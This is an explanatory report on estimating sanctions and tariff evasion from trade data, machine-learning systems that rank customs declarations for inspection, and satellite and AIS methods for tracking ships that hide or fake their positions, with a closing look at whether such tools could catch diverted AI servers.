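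Freight costs, shipping times and mismatched codes can't easily explain such a change, because they also existed before 2022. The researchers also compared sanctioned goods with other goods, and the three countries with the rest of the world. The ratio fell by around 30% more for sanctioned industrial goods than for unsanctioned ones, and by 18% more for dual-use goods. The drop was only about 6% in neutral countries that border the customs union but don't belong to it, plausibly because border officers there record whether goods leave. After the EU restricted the transit of dual-use goods through Russia in February 2023, missing trade in those goods declined somewhat relative to other goods.

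This is strong evidence that many of the goods stayed in Russia, but weaker evidence about the total supply, because extra exports of sanctioned goods to the three countries equaled only about 10% of the fall in direct exports to Russia.

More recent studies don't fully agree on where the rest came from. Ito (2026), in *EU's Export Embargoes on Russia*, used data up to 2024 and estimated that the embargoes cut direct EU exports of sanctioned goods to Russia by 73%. Exports of these goods to Russia from Azerbaijan, Iran and Kazakhstan rose by 63%. Ito found only limited evidence that the products such countries bought from the EU were the same ones they sold to Russia. Much of the replacement seems to have come from other suppliers, especially China, India and Turkey.

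In *Chinese Export Gains, EU Export Losses, and Russian Import Reorientation*, however, Sjöholm (2026) found that intermediary countries accounted for a substantial share in addition to China's own sales. The choice of countries may explain part of the difference, because Sjöholm included Hong Kong, Armenia and Kyrgyzstan among the possible routes. Hong Kong matters in particular. A February 2026 study by the German Ifo Institute, summarized in osna.fm's *EU Military Goods Still Reach Russia via Third Countries, Study Finds*, estimated that 16% of the sanctioned items entering Russia came through Hong Kong, compared with 36% through Turkey, 23% through China and 10% through the United Arab Emirates.

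Enforcement appears to have helped. Scheckenhofer, Teti and colleagues report in *The Effectiveness of EU Export Bans on Military Goods* that stronger enforcement and pressure on intermediary countries in early 2024 reduced exports to 8% of their pre-war level. But *CHP tracker Q1 2026* (2026), from the Ukrainian research institute KSE, points out that the same pressure gives those countries a reason to hide the remaining exports. Russia has also stopped publishing its customs data, so nobody can compare its imports with its partners' exports. KSE thinks that relying on the partners' data alone almost certainly leads to an undercount.

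Comparing both countries' figures doesn't always reveal how much they traded. Kharon, a company that sells sanctions data, notes that Kyrgyzstan recorded $4.8 billion of imports from China in one year, while China recorded nearly $22 billion of exports to Kyrgyzstan. The Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, thought that both figures were probably wrong and that the true value lay between them.

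### From $40 billion to $303 billion

Some exporters also route goods through other countries to avoid American tariffs. On August 13, 2026, the White House published *The Great Transshipment Scam*, which accuses exporters, mainly Chinese ones, of sending goods to the United States through more than 40 countries with falsely declared origins. It was written partly to argue for tougher customs enforcement, including a planned AI system called the "Detective Border", but it is useful because it collects five estimates of the same problem.

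| Source of the estimate | Billions of dollars a year | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | 40 | Trade that a statistical model of 2023 product flows attributes to rerouting |
| Council of Economic Advisers, the president's economists | 60 (range 34.2 to 89.6) | Products under the 2018 tariffs that China sold less of to the US and more of to a third country, while that country sold more to the US (all measured as shares of imports) |
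| Exiger, a supply-chain data company | 75 (between 51.1 and about 100) | Imports that match Chinese shipments to a third country in code, timing and value, plus an allowance for countries and products it did not screen |
| Department of Commerce | 109 | The fall in US imports from China in 459 product categories where imports from elsewhere rose |
| Altana, another supply-chain data company | 303 | Goods that move from one facility to another in a third country, and then to the US |

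The Council's range comes from valuing the same list of products in two ways. The low figure includes only the increase in a third country's share of US imports since the tariffs, while the high figure can include all of its trade in the product, even trade that existed before 2018.

The definitions give different results when a factory really moves. Suppose a Chinese company stops exporting $50 million of pumps to the United States and instead makes them from Chinese castings at a new plant in Vietnam. If the work in Vietnam turns the castings into a new article, the pumps are legally Vietnamese. Commerce's method would still count all $50 million, and Altana's might too. Exiger's matching should leave the pumps out, because the castings enter Vietnam under one code and the pumps leave under another.

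Commerce also tried a stricter test with records of individual transactions. It counted goods only when the same local region imported a product from China and exported a product with the same eight-digit code to the United States in the same quarter. The total for Mexico, India and Vietnam alone was $67 billion in 2025. The White House regards this as a powerful check on the $109 billion. But the $67 billion is more than Goldman Sachs's estimate and the Council's midpoint, even though neither of those is limited to the three countries. Even the stricter test can't show whether the goods that left were the ones that had arrived. A region might import Chinese motors for its own factories while exporting motors it made itself.

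The White House argues that the five estimates point in the same direction, and all five do suggest that tens of billions of dollars of trade deserve a closer look. But they are unreliable measurements of illegal transshipment, since the highest is more than seven times the lowest and at least two include lawful trade. The White House report acknowledges that some of the shift reflects real changes in production and that Altana's figure may include legitimate processing.

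The governments it names mostly answered with statements of principle, which Ang (2026) collected in *China, the EU, and Singapore are pushing back*. China's embassy in Washington objected to stretching national security to suppress Chinese companies. A European Commission spokesperson said the EU's rules and regulatory autonomy were not up for negotiation. Singapore's trade ministry said it took compliance seriously and did not condone businesses using their association with Singapore to get around other countries' laws. None of these replies addressed the methods.

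*White House Transshipment Report Signals Increased Scrutiny of Country-of-Origin Claims* (2026), from the law firm Arnold & Porter, warns that it is risky to infer transshipment from changes in trade flows, particularly for Vietnam and Mexico, where many companies have lawfully moved production. *Washington’s $70 Billion in Lost Protection*, from the pro-tariff Coalition for Prosperous America, describes its own comparison of Chinese exports and American imports as a screening tool and concedes that matching flows do not prove that specific goods were transshipped.

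### The $112 billion between China and the United States

News coverage of the White House report often added that China had reported exporting $112 billion more to the United States in 2025 than American figures showed arriving. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘If your tariff was 0%, there’s no need to commit fraud’*, cited this gap and suggested that the fraud might therefore be even larger than the White House thought. The figure was already six months old and came from a Bloomberg story of February 2026, republished by ThePrint as *China’s $112 billion cargo gap shows record suspected US tariff evasion* (2026), which reported that as much as a quarter of China's shipments may have escaped the tariffs.

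Most of this gap does not come from transshipment. If a trader sends Chinese pumps to Vietnam, relabels them and ships them on to the United States, China typically records an export to Vietnam and the United States records an import from Vietnam, so the pumps appear in neither of the two figures behind the $112 billion.

Liberty Street Economics' *U.S. Imports from China Have Fallen by Less Than U.S. Data Indicate* (2025), from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's blog, examines the same gap in earlier years. In 2018 the United States recorded about $72 billion more in imports from China than China recorded in exports. By 2024 it recorded $85 billion less. The change began when the first tariffs arrived in 2018, which makes evasion a natural suspect, but there are at least three causes:

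- American importers understate the value of goods to pay less duty. This took around $55 billion off the US figure in 2020.
- Chinese companies overstate or invent exports to claim tax rebates at home, which added about $12 billion to China's figure that year.
- Until the rules changed, parcels worth less than $800 could enter the United States duty-free. China's export figures include at least some of them, while US import figures leave them out. They were probably worth more than $50 billion in 2024.

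Only the first is evasion of US tariffs, and even in that case all the goods may have arrived. The parcels were generally lawful. They may explain less of the 2025 gap, because the US government was already moving to end the exemption that February.

Estimating lost revenue from the gap requires more guesswork. Bloomberg's economists estimated in December 2025 that, if evasion explained the gap, about $3.5 billion in tariffs had gone uncollected since February, according to ThePrint. Applying the lowest tariff difference in the White House report, 25%, to the full $112 billion would give $28 billion. Bloomberg's estimate covers a slightly shorter period, which can't explain an eightfold difference.

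Gaps are most useful when a checker can compare many of them. Fisman and Wei could infer evasion because the gaps rose with the tax across 1,663 products. Chupilkin and colleagues could infer it because the gaps changed suddenly in three countries, and changed more for sanctioned goods. Neither comparison could identify a guilty importer. To accuse one, an investigator would usually need the export filing and the import entry for the same crate, which are held by different governments. AI servers are harder to check because they share a handful of HS codes with ordinary computers. A checker would have few product categories to compare, and would have to look for sudden changes across countries and months instead.

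## How does software choose which customs declarations to inspect?

A customs office holds the import entry for every shipment and can open the crate, so it doesn't have to infer cheating from national totals. But it has the capacity to open few crates. *GraphFC* (Singh, Tsai and colleagues, 2023) reports that about 40% of 90 countries physically inspect less than 5% of shipments. Software can rank the entries so that officers spend their time on the most suspicious ones.

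Most published research concerns the kinds of tariff fraud that Fisman and Wei inferred in China, which are understating the value of goods and declaring false HS codes. For example, an importer who declares a television as a computer monitor may pay no duty instead of 8%.

### From import entry to training data

Suppose an importer brings a used car into Lagos and declares its value as $4,000. The raw figures on the entry are not very informative, because an honest importer could also bring in a car worth $4,000. The software therefore turns the figures into features, which are quantities it can compare across entries.

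| On the import entry | Feature |
|---|---|
| Value of $4,000 including freight and insurance; weight of 1,500 kg | $2.67 per kilogram |
| Taxes of $500 | Taxes are 12.5% of the value |
| Value of $3,500 without freight and insurance | 87.5% of the full value |
| Importer's ID number | 1 if the importer's past fraud rate is among the worst tenth, otherwise 0 |
| Date | Day, week and month of the year |

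A model then scores how likely the car's entry is to be fraudulent. If 5,000 entries arrive that week and officers can inspect 1% of them, they take the 50 with the highest scores. Say the car's entry is one of them, and an officer finds that the car is really worth $9,000. The officer corrects the value and charges more duty. The office adds the entry to the model's training data with two labels, "fraud" and the amount of extra duty, and retrains the model. If the entry had ranked 51st, the car would have left the port uninspected and the entry would have no label.

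### Rules, labels and outliers

The simplest way to choose is to write rules, such as "inspect every used car valued below $2 per kilogram." ASYCUDA, a customs system designed by the United Nations and used in more than 90 countries, supports rules like this. Such rules need no training data, and officers can see why a car was flagged. But experts have to keep updating them, and an importer who guesses the threshold can avoid inspection under this rule by declaring $2.10 per kilogram.

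A supervised model learns from entries that officers have already inspected. It can pick up combinations of features that no expert would think to write down, but it needs thousands of inspection results and mostly finds frauds that resemble the ones officers caught before.

Unsupervised anomaly detection looks for unusual entries and needs no fraud labels. One method, the isolation forest, repeatedly splits the entries at random points. An entry that ends up alone after only a few splits is unlike the rest. This can expose a new trick, but it also flags legitimate but unusual shipments, such as a vintage racing car, and misses frauds that look ordinary.

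Kim, Tsai and colleagues (2020), in *DATE*, compared all three approaches on 1.9 million Nigerian import entries from 2013 to 2017. Nigeria was inspecting nearly every shipment, so the researchers knew which entries were fraudulent, apart from goods smuggled in with no entry at all. They trained the models mainly on the earlier years and tested them on 276,440 entries from 2017, of which 2.24% were fraudulent. These are the results when officers inspect the top 1%:

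| How the entries are ranked | Share of inspected entries that are fraudulent | Share of all frauds found | Share of extra duty found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest declared value | 2.8% | 1.2% | 15.2% |
| Importers with the worst records | 11.4% | 5.1% | 4.4% |
| Isolation forest | 5.6% | 2.5% | 14.3% |
| Boosted decision trees, a standard supervised model | 90.0% | 40.2% | 24.6% |
| DATE, by probability of fraud | 92.7% | 41.3% | 45.0% |
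| DATE, by expected extra duty | 82.3% | 36.6% | 49.3% |

The isolation forest did two and a half times as well as choosing at random, while the supervised models, which learn from labels, did about forty times as well. Labels clearly help a lot when an office has them. The two rules in the table are crude, so the test is less fair to the elaborate rule systems some customs offices run.

The paper's abstract reports 92.7% precision and 49.3% of the revenue from inspecting 1% of trade, but the table shows that these figures come from different rankings, so a customs office has to choose one ranking.

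### How DATE works

DATE (Dual Attentive Tree-aware Embedding) starts with ordinary boosted decision trees. Each tree sorts entries with yes-or-no tests, such as whether the goods weigh more than 100 kilograms, and each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. DATE uses 100 trees, each with up to four tests in a row. The car from Lagos reaches one endpoint, or leaf, in every tree, so 100 leaves describe it. Each leaf stands for a combination of conditions, such as "over 100 kilograms and more than five items."

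A standard boosted model would add up one number per leaf. DATE instead represents each leaf by a list of 16 numbers, called an embedding, which it adjusts during training. Attention, the technique that language models use to relate words to each other, then works in two steps. DATE first adjusts each leaf's embedding in light of the other 99, because a low price may matter more if the importer also has a bad record. It then gives each leaf a weight that depends on the importer and the goods code, and adds up the results:

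summary of the entry = α₁s₁ + α₂s₂ + … + α₁₀₀s₁₀₀

Here s₁ is the adjusted embedding of the first leaf, α₁ is its weight, and the weights add up to 1. The World Customs Organization's *WCO BACUDA experts develop and share a neural network model* (2020) compares this weighting to running an office with 100 risk analysts. The head of the office gives more weight to reports from analysts who specialize in the importer or the goods in question, instead of simply averaging all the reports.

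DATE combines the summary with embeddings for the importer and the goods code, and makes two predictions: the probability of fraud and the extra duty an inspection would bring in. During training it minimizes the errors in both at once:

total error = fraud error + 10 × revenue error + a penalty for large parameters

Predicting fraud and extra duty together helps mainly with revenue. When Kim and colleagues trained the model on fraud alone, the share of extra duty it found in the top 1% of entries fell from 45.0% to 35.1%, but the share of inspected entries that were fraudulent fell only from 92.7% to 90.7%. The standard boosted trees reached 90.0% on that second measure, so most of DATE's advantage over them was in finding the frauds that cost the government most.

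More inspections find more fraud, but with diminishing returns. Inspecting the top-ranked 5% of entries found 86% of the frauds, and inspecting the top 10% found 90%. At 10%, only about one inspection in five found fraud, but only 2.24% of all entries were fraudulent, so even a perfect model could not have done much better.

A flaw in the data makes these results less certain. Nigeria's system stored two sets of values for each fraudulent entry, the importer's and the one officers entered after inspection. Because of a technical problem, the researchers received only the corrected values. The model may therefore have learned to recognize traces of the officers' corrections, which would not yet exist when a new shipment arrived.

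The researchers checked this by multiplying the values and taxes of fraudulent entries by 0.6, which made them about as high on average as those of honest ones. The share of inspected entries that were fraudulent stayed at about 93%, which suggests that the result didn't depend on fraudulent entries having generally higher values. But multiplying values and taxes by the same number doesn't change the ratio between them, which is one of the model's features, so any trace the correction left in that ratio would have remained. A second check with randomly varying multipliers gave similar results.

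DATE can also show an officer which rules carried the most weight. It gave a used Toyota Venza valued at $16,863 a fraud score of 0.98, and the two main rules behind that score both involved low taxes relative to value. This explanation is useful if the importer declared the $16,863, but officers may have set that value.

### Linking entries when few have labels

Nigeria inspected everything, but few countries do, so most have far fewer labels to train on. Singh and colleagues, who include some of DATE's developers, designed GraphFC for countries with few labels. They tested it on import entries from three unnamed countries, A, B and C. To imitate a country that inspects 5% of its imports, they kept the labels of a random 5% of the training entries and hid the rest.

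In country B, DATE found far fewer frauds when it was trained on fewer labels. Inspecting the 5% of entries it ranked highest found 83% of the frauds when it was trained on every label, but 11.5% when it was trained on 5% of the labels.

GraphFC makes better use of the remaining labels by connecting entries that share an importer or goods code. It represents each entry, importer and goods code as a point in a network, then links each entry to its importer and code. A million entries need two million links this way. Linking every pair of similar entries directly would serve the same purpose but could require hundreds of billions.

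Information then travels along the links. Suppose a company that has never imported anything files an entry for brake pads. DATE has no embedding for a new importer and uses zeros instead. GraphFC can use data from other shipments of brake pads, including uninspected ones. The features of those entries pass to the point for brake pads, and from there to the new entry. An attention step sets how much each neighbor counts.

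Training has two stages. In the first, GraphFC learns to give linked entries similar embeddings. This doesn't require fraud labels, so it can use all the entries. In the second, it learns from the labeled entries to predict fraud and extra duty, as DATE does.

The paper's headline is a gain of up to 252% in recall, which is the share of all frauds that the inspections find. This is the result for country B with 5% of the labels and the top 5% of entries inspected, where recall rose from DATE's 11.5% to 40.5%. The other two countries were less impressive:

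| Country | DATE, 5% of labels | GraphFC, 5% of labels | DATE, all labels | GraphFC, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12.9% | 11.8% | 21.9% | 22.2% |
| B | 11.5% | 40.5% | 82.9% | 80.1% |
| C | 24.9% | 28.2% | 28.0% | 31.0% |

In country A, the main version of GraphFC did slightly worse than DATE, although a variant that combined neighbors differently reached 15.2%. The gain in country B may have been so large because about half of the test entries there came from importers absent from the training data. Among those entries, 54% of GraphFC's top-ranked 1% were fraudulent, compared with 7% of DATE's.

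The links seem to explain much of the gain. When Singh and colleagues removed all the unlabeled entries from GraphFC's training in country B, its recall fell from 40.6% to 29.8% but stayed far above DATE's.

### Why some inspections should be random

The GraphFC test made the task easier for every model by choosing the labeled entries at random. A real customs office gets labels only for the shipments it decides to inspect, which statisticians call the selective labels problem. If a model gives furniture shipments low scores, officers stop opening them. Any fraud in those shipments then goes unlabeled, so the next version of the model gets no data that would raise their scores.

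This gets worse when trade changes. Concept drift means that the patterns a model learned stop matching the data it receives, for instance when importers change suppliers or find new ways to cheat. DATE's developers ran into it when they tried the model in a live customs office. Kim, Mai and colleagues (2020), in *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection*, say that drift could be fatal to the model's performance. In one country they studied, which they call T, two countries supplied most of the goods in one product group in 2015, but a third country had taken over by 2017.

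The team then simulated several years of inspections in three African countries. Each simulation began with a month of labeled data and a 100% inspection rate, which then fell by ten percentage points a week until it reached 10%. After that, the model only received labels for entries it had chosen, and the researchers retrained it every week. They compared DATE with a mixed strategy, in which DATE chose 90% of the inspections and the other 10% were random. A score of 1 means finding the most extra duty possible with the same number of inspections.

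| Country | DATE chooses all inspections | 10% of inspections are random |
|---|---|---|
| M | 0.596 | 0.615 |
| N | 0.832 | 0.840 |
| T | 0.156 | 0.567 |

Random inspections rarely find much duty themselves, but in country T they more than tripled the score because they provided labels for goods the model would otherwise not have selected. More sophisticated ways of choosing the 10%, such as picking entries with uncertain predictions, raised the score only to about 0.577, so an office could get nearly all the benefit by choosing at random.

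The best share of inspections to choose at random seems to vary. Mai, Hoang and colleagues (2021), in *Customs Fraud Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift*, ran similar simulations with ordinary boosted trees in four African countries. The best share was 20% in one country, 10% in another, and zero in countries M and N. The result for M and N conflicts slightly with the earlier study, in which choosing 10% at random helped a little in both countries. The differences in those countries are small, and the two studies used different models.

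Since an office can't know the best share in advance, Mai and colleagues built a system to adjust it. The system measures how much incoming entries differ from those of the past four weeks, then picks a share near that figure, favoring shares that have worked well before. It helped most with importers that were new to the model. In country T, a model that chose every inspection found 1.1% of the extra duty available from new importers, while the adjusting system found 13.2%.

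Random inspections also let an office estimate how common fraud is, which it can't do by inspecting only the declarations ranked as riskiest. They are hard to evade, too, because an importer who works out which patterns the model flags can avoid those patterns but can't predict which declarations will be picked at random.

### Newer tests, from refrigerants to HS codes

DATE's developers have also worked on the shortage of data. The IBS Data Science Group's *BACUDA* describes a platform for sharing knowledge between customs administrations, so that one with few records can build a model with little support. It also describes a synthetic set of import entries that outsiders can use for testing. The group is part of South Korea's Institute for Basic Science and contributed to all four studies above, so most of this evidence comes from one set of connected researchers.

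Other recent work doesn't use inspection results. Bin Ramli (2025), in *Pattern Recognition of Ozone-Depleting Substance Exports in Global Trade Data*, applied anomaly detection to 100,000 trade records relevant to the Montreal Protocol. The software grouped shipments by value and weight, looked for unusual prices per kilogram and very large trades, flagged vague descriptions, and combined the findings into one priority score. It marked 1,288 shipments as high priority. The paper cites a jump in very large trades in early 2021, when a new American law began to affect the market, as evidence that the method works. The jump shows that the software detects changes in trade, but not that it finds illegal shipments, because companies may lawfully stock up before a new rule and nobody inspected the 1,288 shipments.

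The same problem affects the 93.75% accuracy reported in *Pattern Recognition of Scrap Plastic Misclassification in Global Trade Data* (Bin Ramli, 2025) for a supervised model that identified high-risk product groups. The study looked for plastic waste that traders had filed under the codes of more valuable plastics, using rising volume combined with falling price as the warning sign. Its data came from the UN's Comtrade statistics, which contain no inspection results, so the figure probably measures agreement with the study's own definition of high risk. It therefore isn't comparable with DATE's 92.7%.

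Language models could also help by reading the description of the goods and suggesting an HS code. If the model's code differs from the importer's, an officer can check the declaration. *ATLAS* (2025) tested this on 200 rulings in which American customs officials had decided a product's code. The best model, a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 adapted to the task, got all ten digits right in 40% of cases. An office that flagged every disagreement with such a model would mostly find the model's mistakes. However, 40% is probably too pessimistic for today's routine shipments, because importers tend to ask for rulings when a product is hard to classify, and Llama 3.3 dates from 2024.

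Smaller models can run on a single computer at a port. *Trie Constraints and Hierarchy-Aware Semantic Alignment for HS Code Prediction* (2026) tests models with up to 14 billion parameters on container descriptions, and restricts their answers to valid sequences of digits so they can't output a code that doesn't exist. The terminal didn't have the containers' real codes, so the researchers used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to generate them. The accuracy scores therefore measure how often a small model's code matches Gemini's, and both could give the same wrong code.

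Better classification would do little to find AI chips. As the GB300 cabinet showed, the correct six-digit code for an AI server also covers ordinary computers. A language model could flag a declaration that mentions graphics processors but uses the code for furniture. If the smuggler writes "office chairs" and files the code for office chairs, there is no mismatch to detect.

### The Detective Border and what already runs

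The most ambitious plan is the AI-enabled "Detective Border" proposed in the White House report on transshipment. It is meant to help US Customs and Border Protection distinguish goods made in a foreign country from goods that only pass through it. It was still in development in August 2026.

Suppose a company in Vietnam ships 50,000 electric motors a year to the United States and says it made them. Anomaly detection might flag the company because its exports began a month after a tariff increase on Chinese motors. Link analysis, which maps connections between companies, might show that it has the same owner as a motor factory in China. A production-capacity check would test whether its plant could make 50,000 motors a year. A mirrored-flow check would compare the motors it sends to the United States with motors arriving in Vietnam from China. The planned system would also use routing histories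 and computer vision.

The capacity check is potentially the most valuable of these, because it brings in evidence from outside the customs records. A plant with twelve workers can't make 50,000 motors, however consistent its invoices are. The check also addresses the main weakness of the transshipment estimates, which often couldn't separate relabeled goods from local production. But somebody has to collect reliable information about factories in more than 40 countries, and many factory owners would have a reason to exaggerate their capacity.

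Ownership data may become easier to get. Executive Order 14411, which President Trump signed in 2026, deals with importers' ownership disclosure and business affiliations, but the customs agency had not fully implemented it as of August.

According to the White House report, the agency identified 323,677 shipments with discrepancies after release in the first 526 days of Trump's second term, up from 93,744 in the previous 526 days. The duties it assessed on them rose from $9.6 billion to $25.8 billion. The Detective Border did not exist yet, so it can't be credited with these results. Tariffs also went up and officers were looking harder, so the figures don't show that fraud more than tripled.

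Simpler systems were in use years earlier:

| System | Status |
|---|---|
| Simple rules in ASYCUDA | Available to more than 90 countries by 2020 |
| Machine-learning systems in Brazil and South Korea | In use by 2020 |
| DATE | Live pilot at two Nigerian ports from March 2020; anyone can download the code |
| GraphFC | Tests on past import entries; code also public |
| Detective Border | In development in August 2026 |

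The World Customs Organization ran the DATE pilot through BACUDA, a research project on customs data that it started in 2019. In three planned phases, researchers would compare the model's predictions with inspection results, then show officers the predictions before they inspected, and finally let Nigeria inspect fewer shipments. The follow-up studies on drift used simulations with past data, so they don't show whether officers who used DATE caught more fraud than officers who didn't.

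### Would this work for export control?

All four studies with inspection results used import entries and looked for unpaid duty. An export-control office looking for diverted AI servers would have to change several things.

The easiest change is to drop the revenue prediction, since an exporter of AI servers isn't evading import duty. DATE detected fraud almost as well without it. Dropping it would remove DATE's main advantage over ordinary boosted trees, but the office could use those instead.

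Losing the price signal is more serious. An importer who undervalues a car has to declare a low price, which the model can compare with the prices of other cars, but a smuggler who names a false end user can declare the correct goods, weight and value. Other clues may carry over better. In the Nigerian data, 2.5% of entries from new importers were fraudulent, compared with 1.6% of those from the most frequent importers, and chip smugglers can also set up new companies. GraphFC's links could connect buyers that share an address or a freight forwarder, though nobody in these studies tried that.

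The hardest part is getting correct labels. If an officer opens a crate of "office chairs" and finds servers, the model can learn from the false description. But if the paperwork says "AI servers for a data center in Malaysia," the officer will find AI servers. The entry goes into the training data as honest, even if the buyer sends the servers to China a month later. With enough of these labels, the model would learn to treat diverted shipments as safe. The correct label might come from a prosecution years later or from an end-use check, in which officials visit to confirm that the goods are where they should be.

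A model for detecting diverted AI servers would also have very few confirmed cases to learn from, whereas DATE had roughly 64,000 fraudulent entries. If one AI server export in 10,000 were diverted, an office that followed 1,000 random shipments to their destinations would probably find no diversions, and most of the shipments that a model flagged would not have been diverted.

With so few known cases, an export-control office would have to rely more on rules and anomaly detection, the approaches that did worst in Nigeria. It could still choose some buyers at random for end-use checks, because if officials visit only those that look suspicious, they won't learn whether the others still have their servers.

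## What do ship tracking and cargo manifests add when chips travel by air?

Customs models start from what a shipper wrote on a form. Ship tracking adds a record, not written by the shipper, of where the vessel carrying the goods went. Investigators have used it for years against illegal trade in coal and oil, where one ship often carries a single cargo. AI servers are harder to follow this way because more than half of the trade in servers, by value, goes by air, and a crate of them often shares the aircraft with other shippers' goods.

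### What makes a voyage look suspicious

AIS is a radio system that reports a ship's identity and position. International rules require it on passenger ships and on other ships above 300 gross tons, a measure of internal volume. The transponder takes the ship's position from GPS and broadcasts at intervals of a few seconds to a few minutes. Coastal stations and satellites pick up the messages, and companies sell the resulting tracks.

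The simplest warning sign is a gap in a ship's tracking signal. If a tanker goes silent for 20 hours and reappears in the same place, it could have sailed 120 nautical miles away at 12 knots and come back. *Sea-cret Agents* (Bavikadi, Shakarian and colleagues, 2025) uses rules learned from ships' past behavior to estimate where a silent ship may have gone. The method found nearly all the hidden ships while searching a smaller area than machine-learning methods needed. But some gaps have innocent causes, since transponders break and satellites miss messages in crowded waters.

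Another sign is a position the ship couldn't have reached. A ship doing 12 knots covers about 2 km in five minutes. If it reports a position 40 km away after that time, it would have had to travel at about 260 knots. Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026), in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, ran this kind of check on more than 367,000 vessels, using data from late November 2024 to early February 2025. Their software predicted each ship's next position from its speed and heading, and flagged any report that put the ship more than 5 km from the prediction, moving faster than 60 knots, or on land.

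A single bad position report is weak evidence, because 36% of vessels in the raw data had at least one position more than 5 km from the predicted one. The software therefore recorded an incident only when at least 70% of a ship's reports over half an hour were impossible, which left 2,663 vessels. It then checked whether the reported positions of nearby ships had jumped at the same time. If they had, the likely cause was GPS interference across the whole area, as happens near wars. The researchers found 31 such areas, 22 of them with strong evidence of false GPS signals.

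If only one ship's reported position jumps, its transponder may be faulty or its crew may be faking the position. The sanctioned oil tanker *Hyperion* repeatedly appeared to be on land near Vladivostok, while other ships on the same route reported normal positions. Raymaker and colleagues identified between 16 and 215 sanctioned ships that were probably faking their positions. The count is 16 under the half-hour rule and 215 if it includes every ship with at least one impossible report, so the true number is probably much closer to 16.

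Crews have good reason to fake a position instead of switching AIS off, because insurers and ports treat silence as a sign of illegal trade, and smugglers' tankers still need insurance and access to ports. Evading sanctions isn't the only motive. On August 27, 2026, the Russian-flagged tanker *Pirop* broadcast two positions at once, one near the Bosporus and the other about 800 km away, according to FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Fakes Ship Locations to Evade Drones* (2026). FleetLeaks analysts think such ships are also hiding from Ukrainian drones.

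Tracks can also reveal meetings at sea. An analyst looks for two ships that slow down far from port and stay side by side for several hours, long enough to transfer oil or coal. Lawful transfers look the same, so a meeting is more suspicious if one of the ships has just left a sanctioned port.

The last sign is a change of identity. Ships often get new names and flags when they change owners, but the IMO number, which identifies the hull, should stay the same for life. Smugglers have got around this by creating fraudulent identities for sanctioned ships, according to research by the non-profit C4ADS described in Reuters' *Smugglers fake ship identities to evade North Korea sanctions* (2021). Even a correct identity may lead only to a shell company.

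### Using radar to find ships that don't broadcast

Satellite radar can detect a ship whose transponder is off, because a metal ship usually reflects more of the signal than the water around it. Radar also works at night and through clouds. In *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*, Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues (2024) used radar images from 2017 to 2021 to map ships in the world's coastal waters. The images covered more than 15% of the ocean, where over 75% of industrial activity takes place.

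Their software first looked for pixels much brighter than the surrounding sea:

brightness of pixel > average of surroundings + n × standard deviation of surroundings

The software marked a pixel if its brightness was more than n standard deviations above the average of the sea around it. The researchers set n between 14 and 24, depending on the satellite and the year. For example, if the surrounding sea had an average brightness of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, then with n at 16 the software would mark a pixel brighter than 26. A neural network then examined each bright spot, rejected false ones such as rocks and ice, and estimated the length of the object. It correctly judged whether an object was there in 97.5% of test cases.

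The next step was to match the radar detections to AIS. This is difficult because a ship may have sent its last message several minutes before the satellite passed. For each possible pair, the researchers calculated:

score = p × L(detect) × L(match)

Here p measures how likely the ship was to be at that spot, given its AIS positions before and after the image. L(detect) is the chance that radar would have seen a ship of that size there, and L(match) reflects how well the ship's length agrees with the length estimated from radar. If a 180-meter tanker broadcast nearby, a 175-meter radar detection would score well and a 40-meter one badly. The software accepted the best matches first. Any unmatched radar detection counted as a ship that the public couldn't track.

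About 63,300 vessels were in the mapped waters at any moment. Between 72% and 76% of the industrial fishing vessels didn't match any AIS signal, compared with 21% to 30% of other vessels, such as tankers and cargo ships. Detection errors probably don't explain much of the mismatch. The radar found more than 95% of ships over 50 meters long, and the researchers estimated that at most about 2% of detections were false.

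But a ship can be unmatched without trying to hide. Countries don't require AIS on every vessel, and most of the unmatched cargo ships and tankers were in parts of Asia where satellites receive AIS poorly. The two radar satellites also imaged a given area only about every six days, so they would miss most transfers at sea that lasted a few hours.

The share of ships without AIS also varies a lot by place. *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar* (Kroodsma, Hochberg and colleagues, 2022) found that these ships accounted for about 35% of longline fishing north of Madagascar but 10% near French Polynesia and Kiribati's Line Islands.

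Newer projects try to combine AIS with other data. *Pairing AIS with RF* (2026) is about matching AIS to satellite detections of ships' radio signals. *DarkVesselNet* (2026) is a design for combining radar and optical images with ship tracks. It handles gaps in AIS but not yet faked positions, and it still needs labeled data to measure how well its matching works. A person is meant to review its alerts, and if several ships could explain one radar detection, the system should list them all.

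### Coal off Ningbo and a tanker off Oman

Radar and AIS can show where a ship was, but investigators usually need a photograph or a boarding party to find out what it was carrying. On October 10, 2019, eight North Korean ships were anchored in Chinese waters off the port of Ningbo-Zhoushan, several carrying coal in breach of UN sanctions. *Photos capture North Korea ships sanctions busting in Chinese waters*, by Nichols, reports that the UN's panel of experts on North Korea published a photograph of them the following April. Another photograph in the panel's report showed a North Korean-flagged ship transferring coal to another vessel near the Chinese port of Lianyungang.

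The UN required countries to inspect North Korean cargo in their territory, so the photographs also suggested that China wasn't enforcing the sanctions properly. The ships were anchored off a major port, so the Chinese authorities can't have had much trouble finding them. Better tracking wouldn't have helped if China didn't want to stop them.

A tanker case from December 2026 shows a more direct use of a ship's identity. The *Soufia 1*, which is on lists of Russia's "shadow fleet", had been sailing around the Arabian Sea for more than a month, according to FleetLeaks' *European Force Boards Russian 'Shadow Fleet' Tanker Off Oman* (2026). On December 1, Spanish forces on an EU naval mission boarded it about 129 km south of Oman. They checked the documents of the 24 crew members and found that the ship was empty and had no valid flag.

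The law of the sea lets a warship board a vessel on the high seas if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that the vessel has no nationality, so the missing flag meant the boarding party didn't have to prove anything about oil. But having no nationality wasn't enough for the EU force to keep the ship, and gCaptain's *EU Releases Stateless Shadow Fleet Tanker Following Landmark Indian Ocean Boarding* (2026) reports that the force released the tanker.

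### Monitoring North Korea after the UN panel

The UN panel reported twice a year until its mandate ended on April 30, 2024, after Russia vetoed its renewal. That October, 11 countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) to continue the work outside the UN. Security Council Report's *May 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) notes that some Security Council members seem to see the new team as less authoritative than a body the Council had created.

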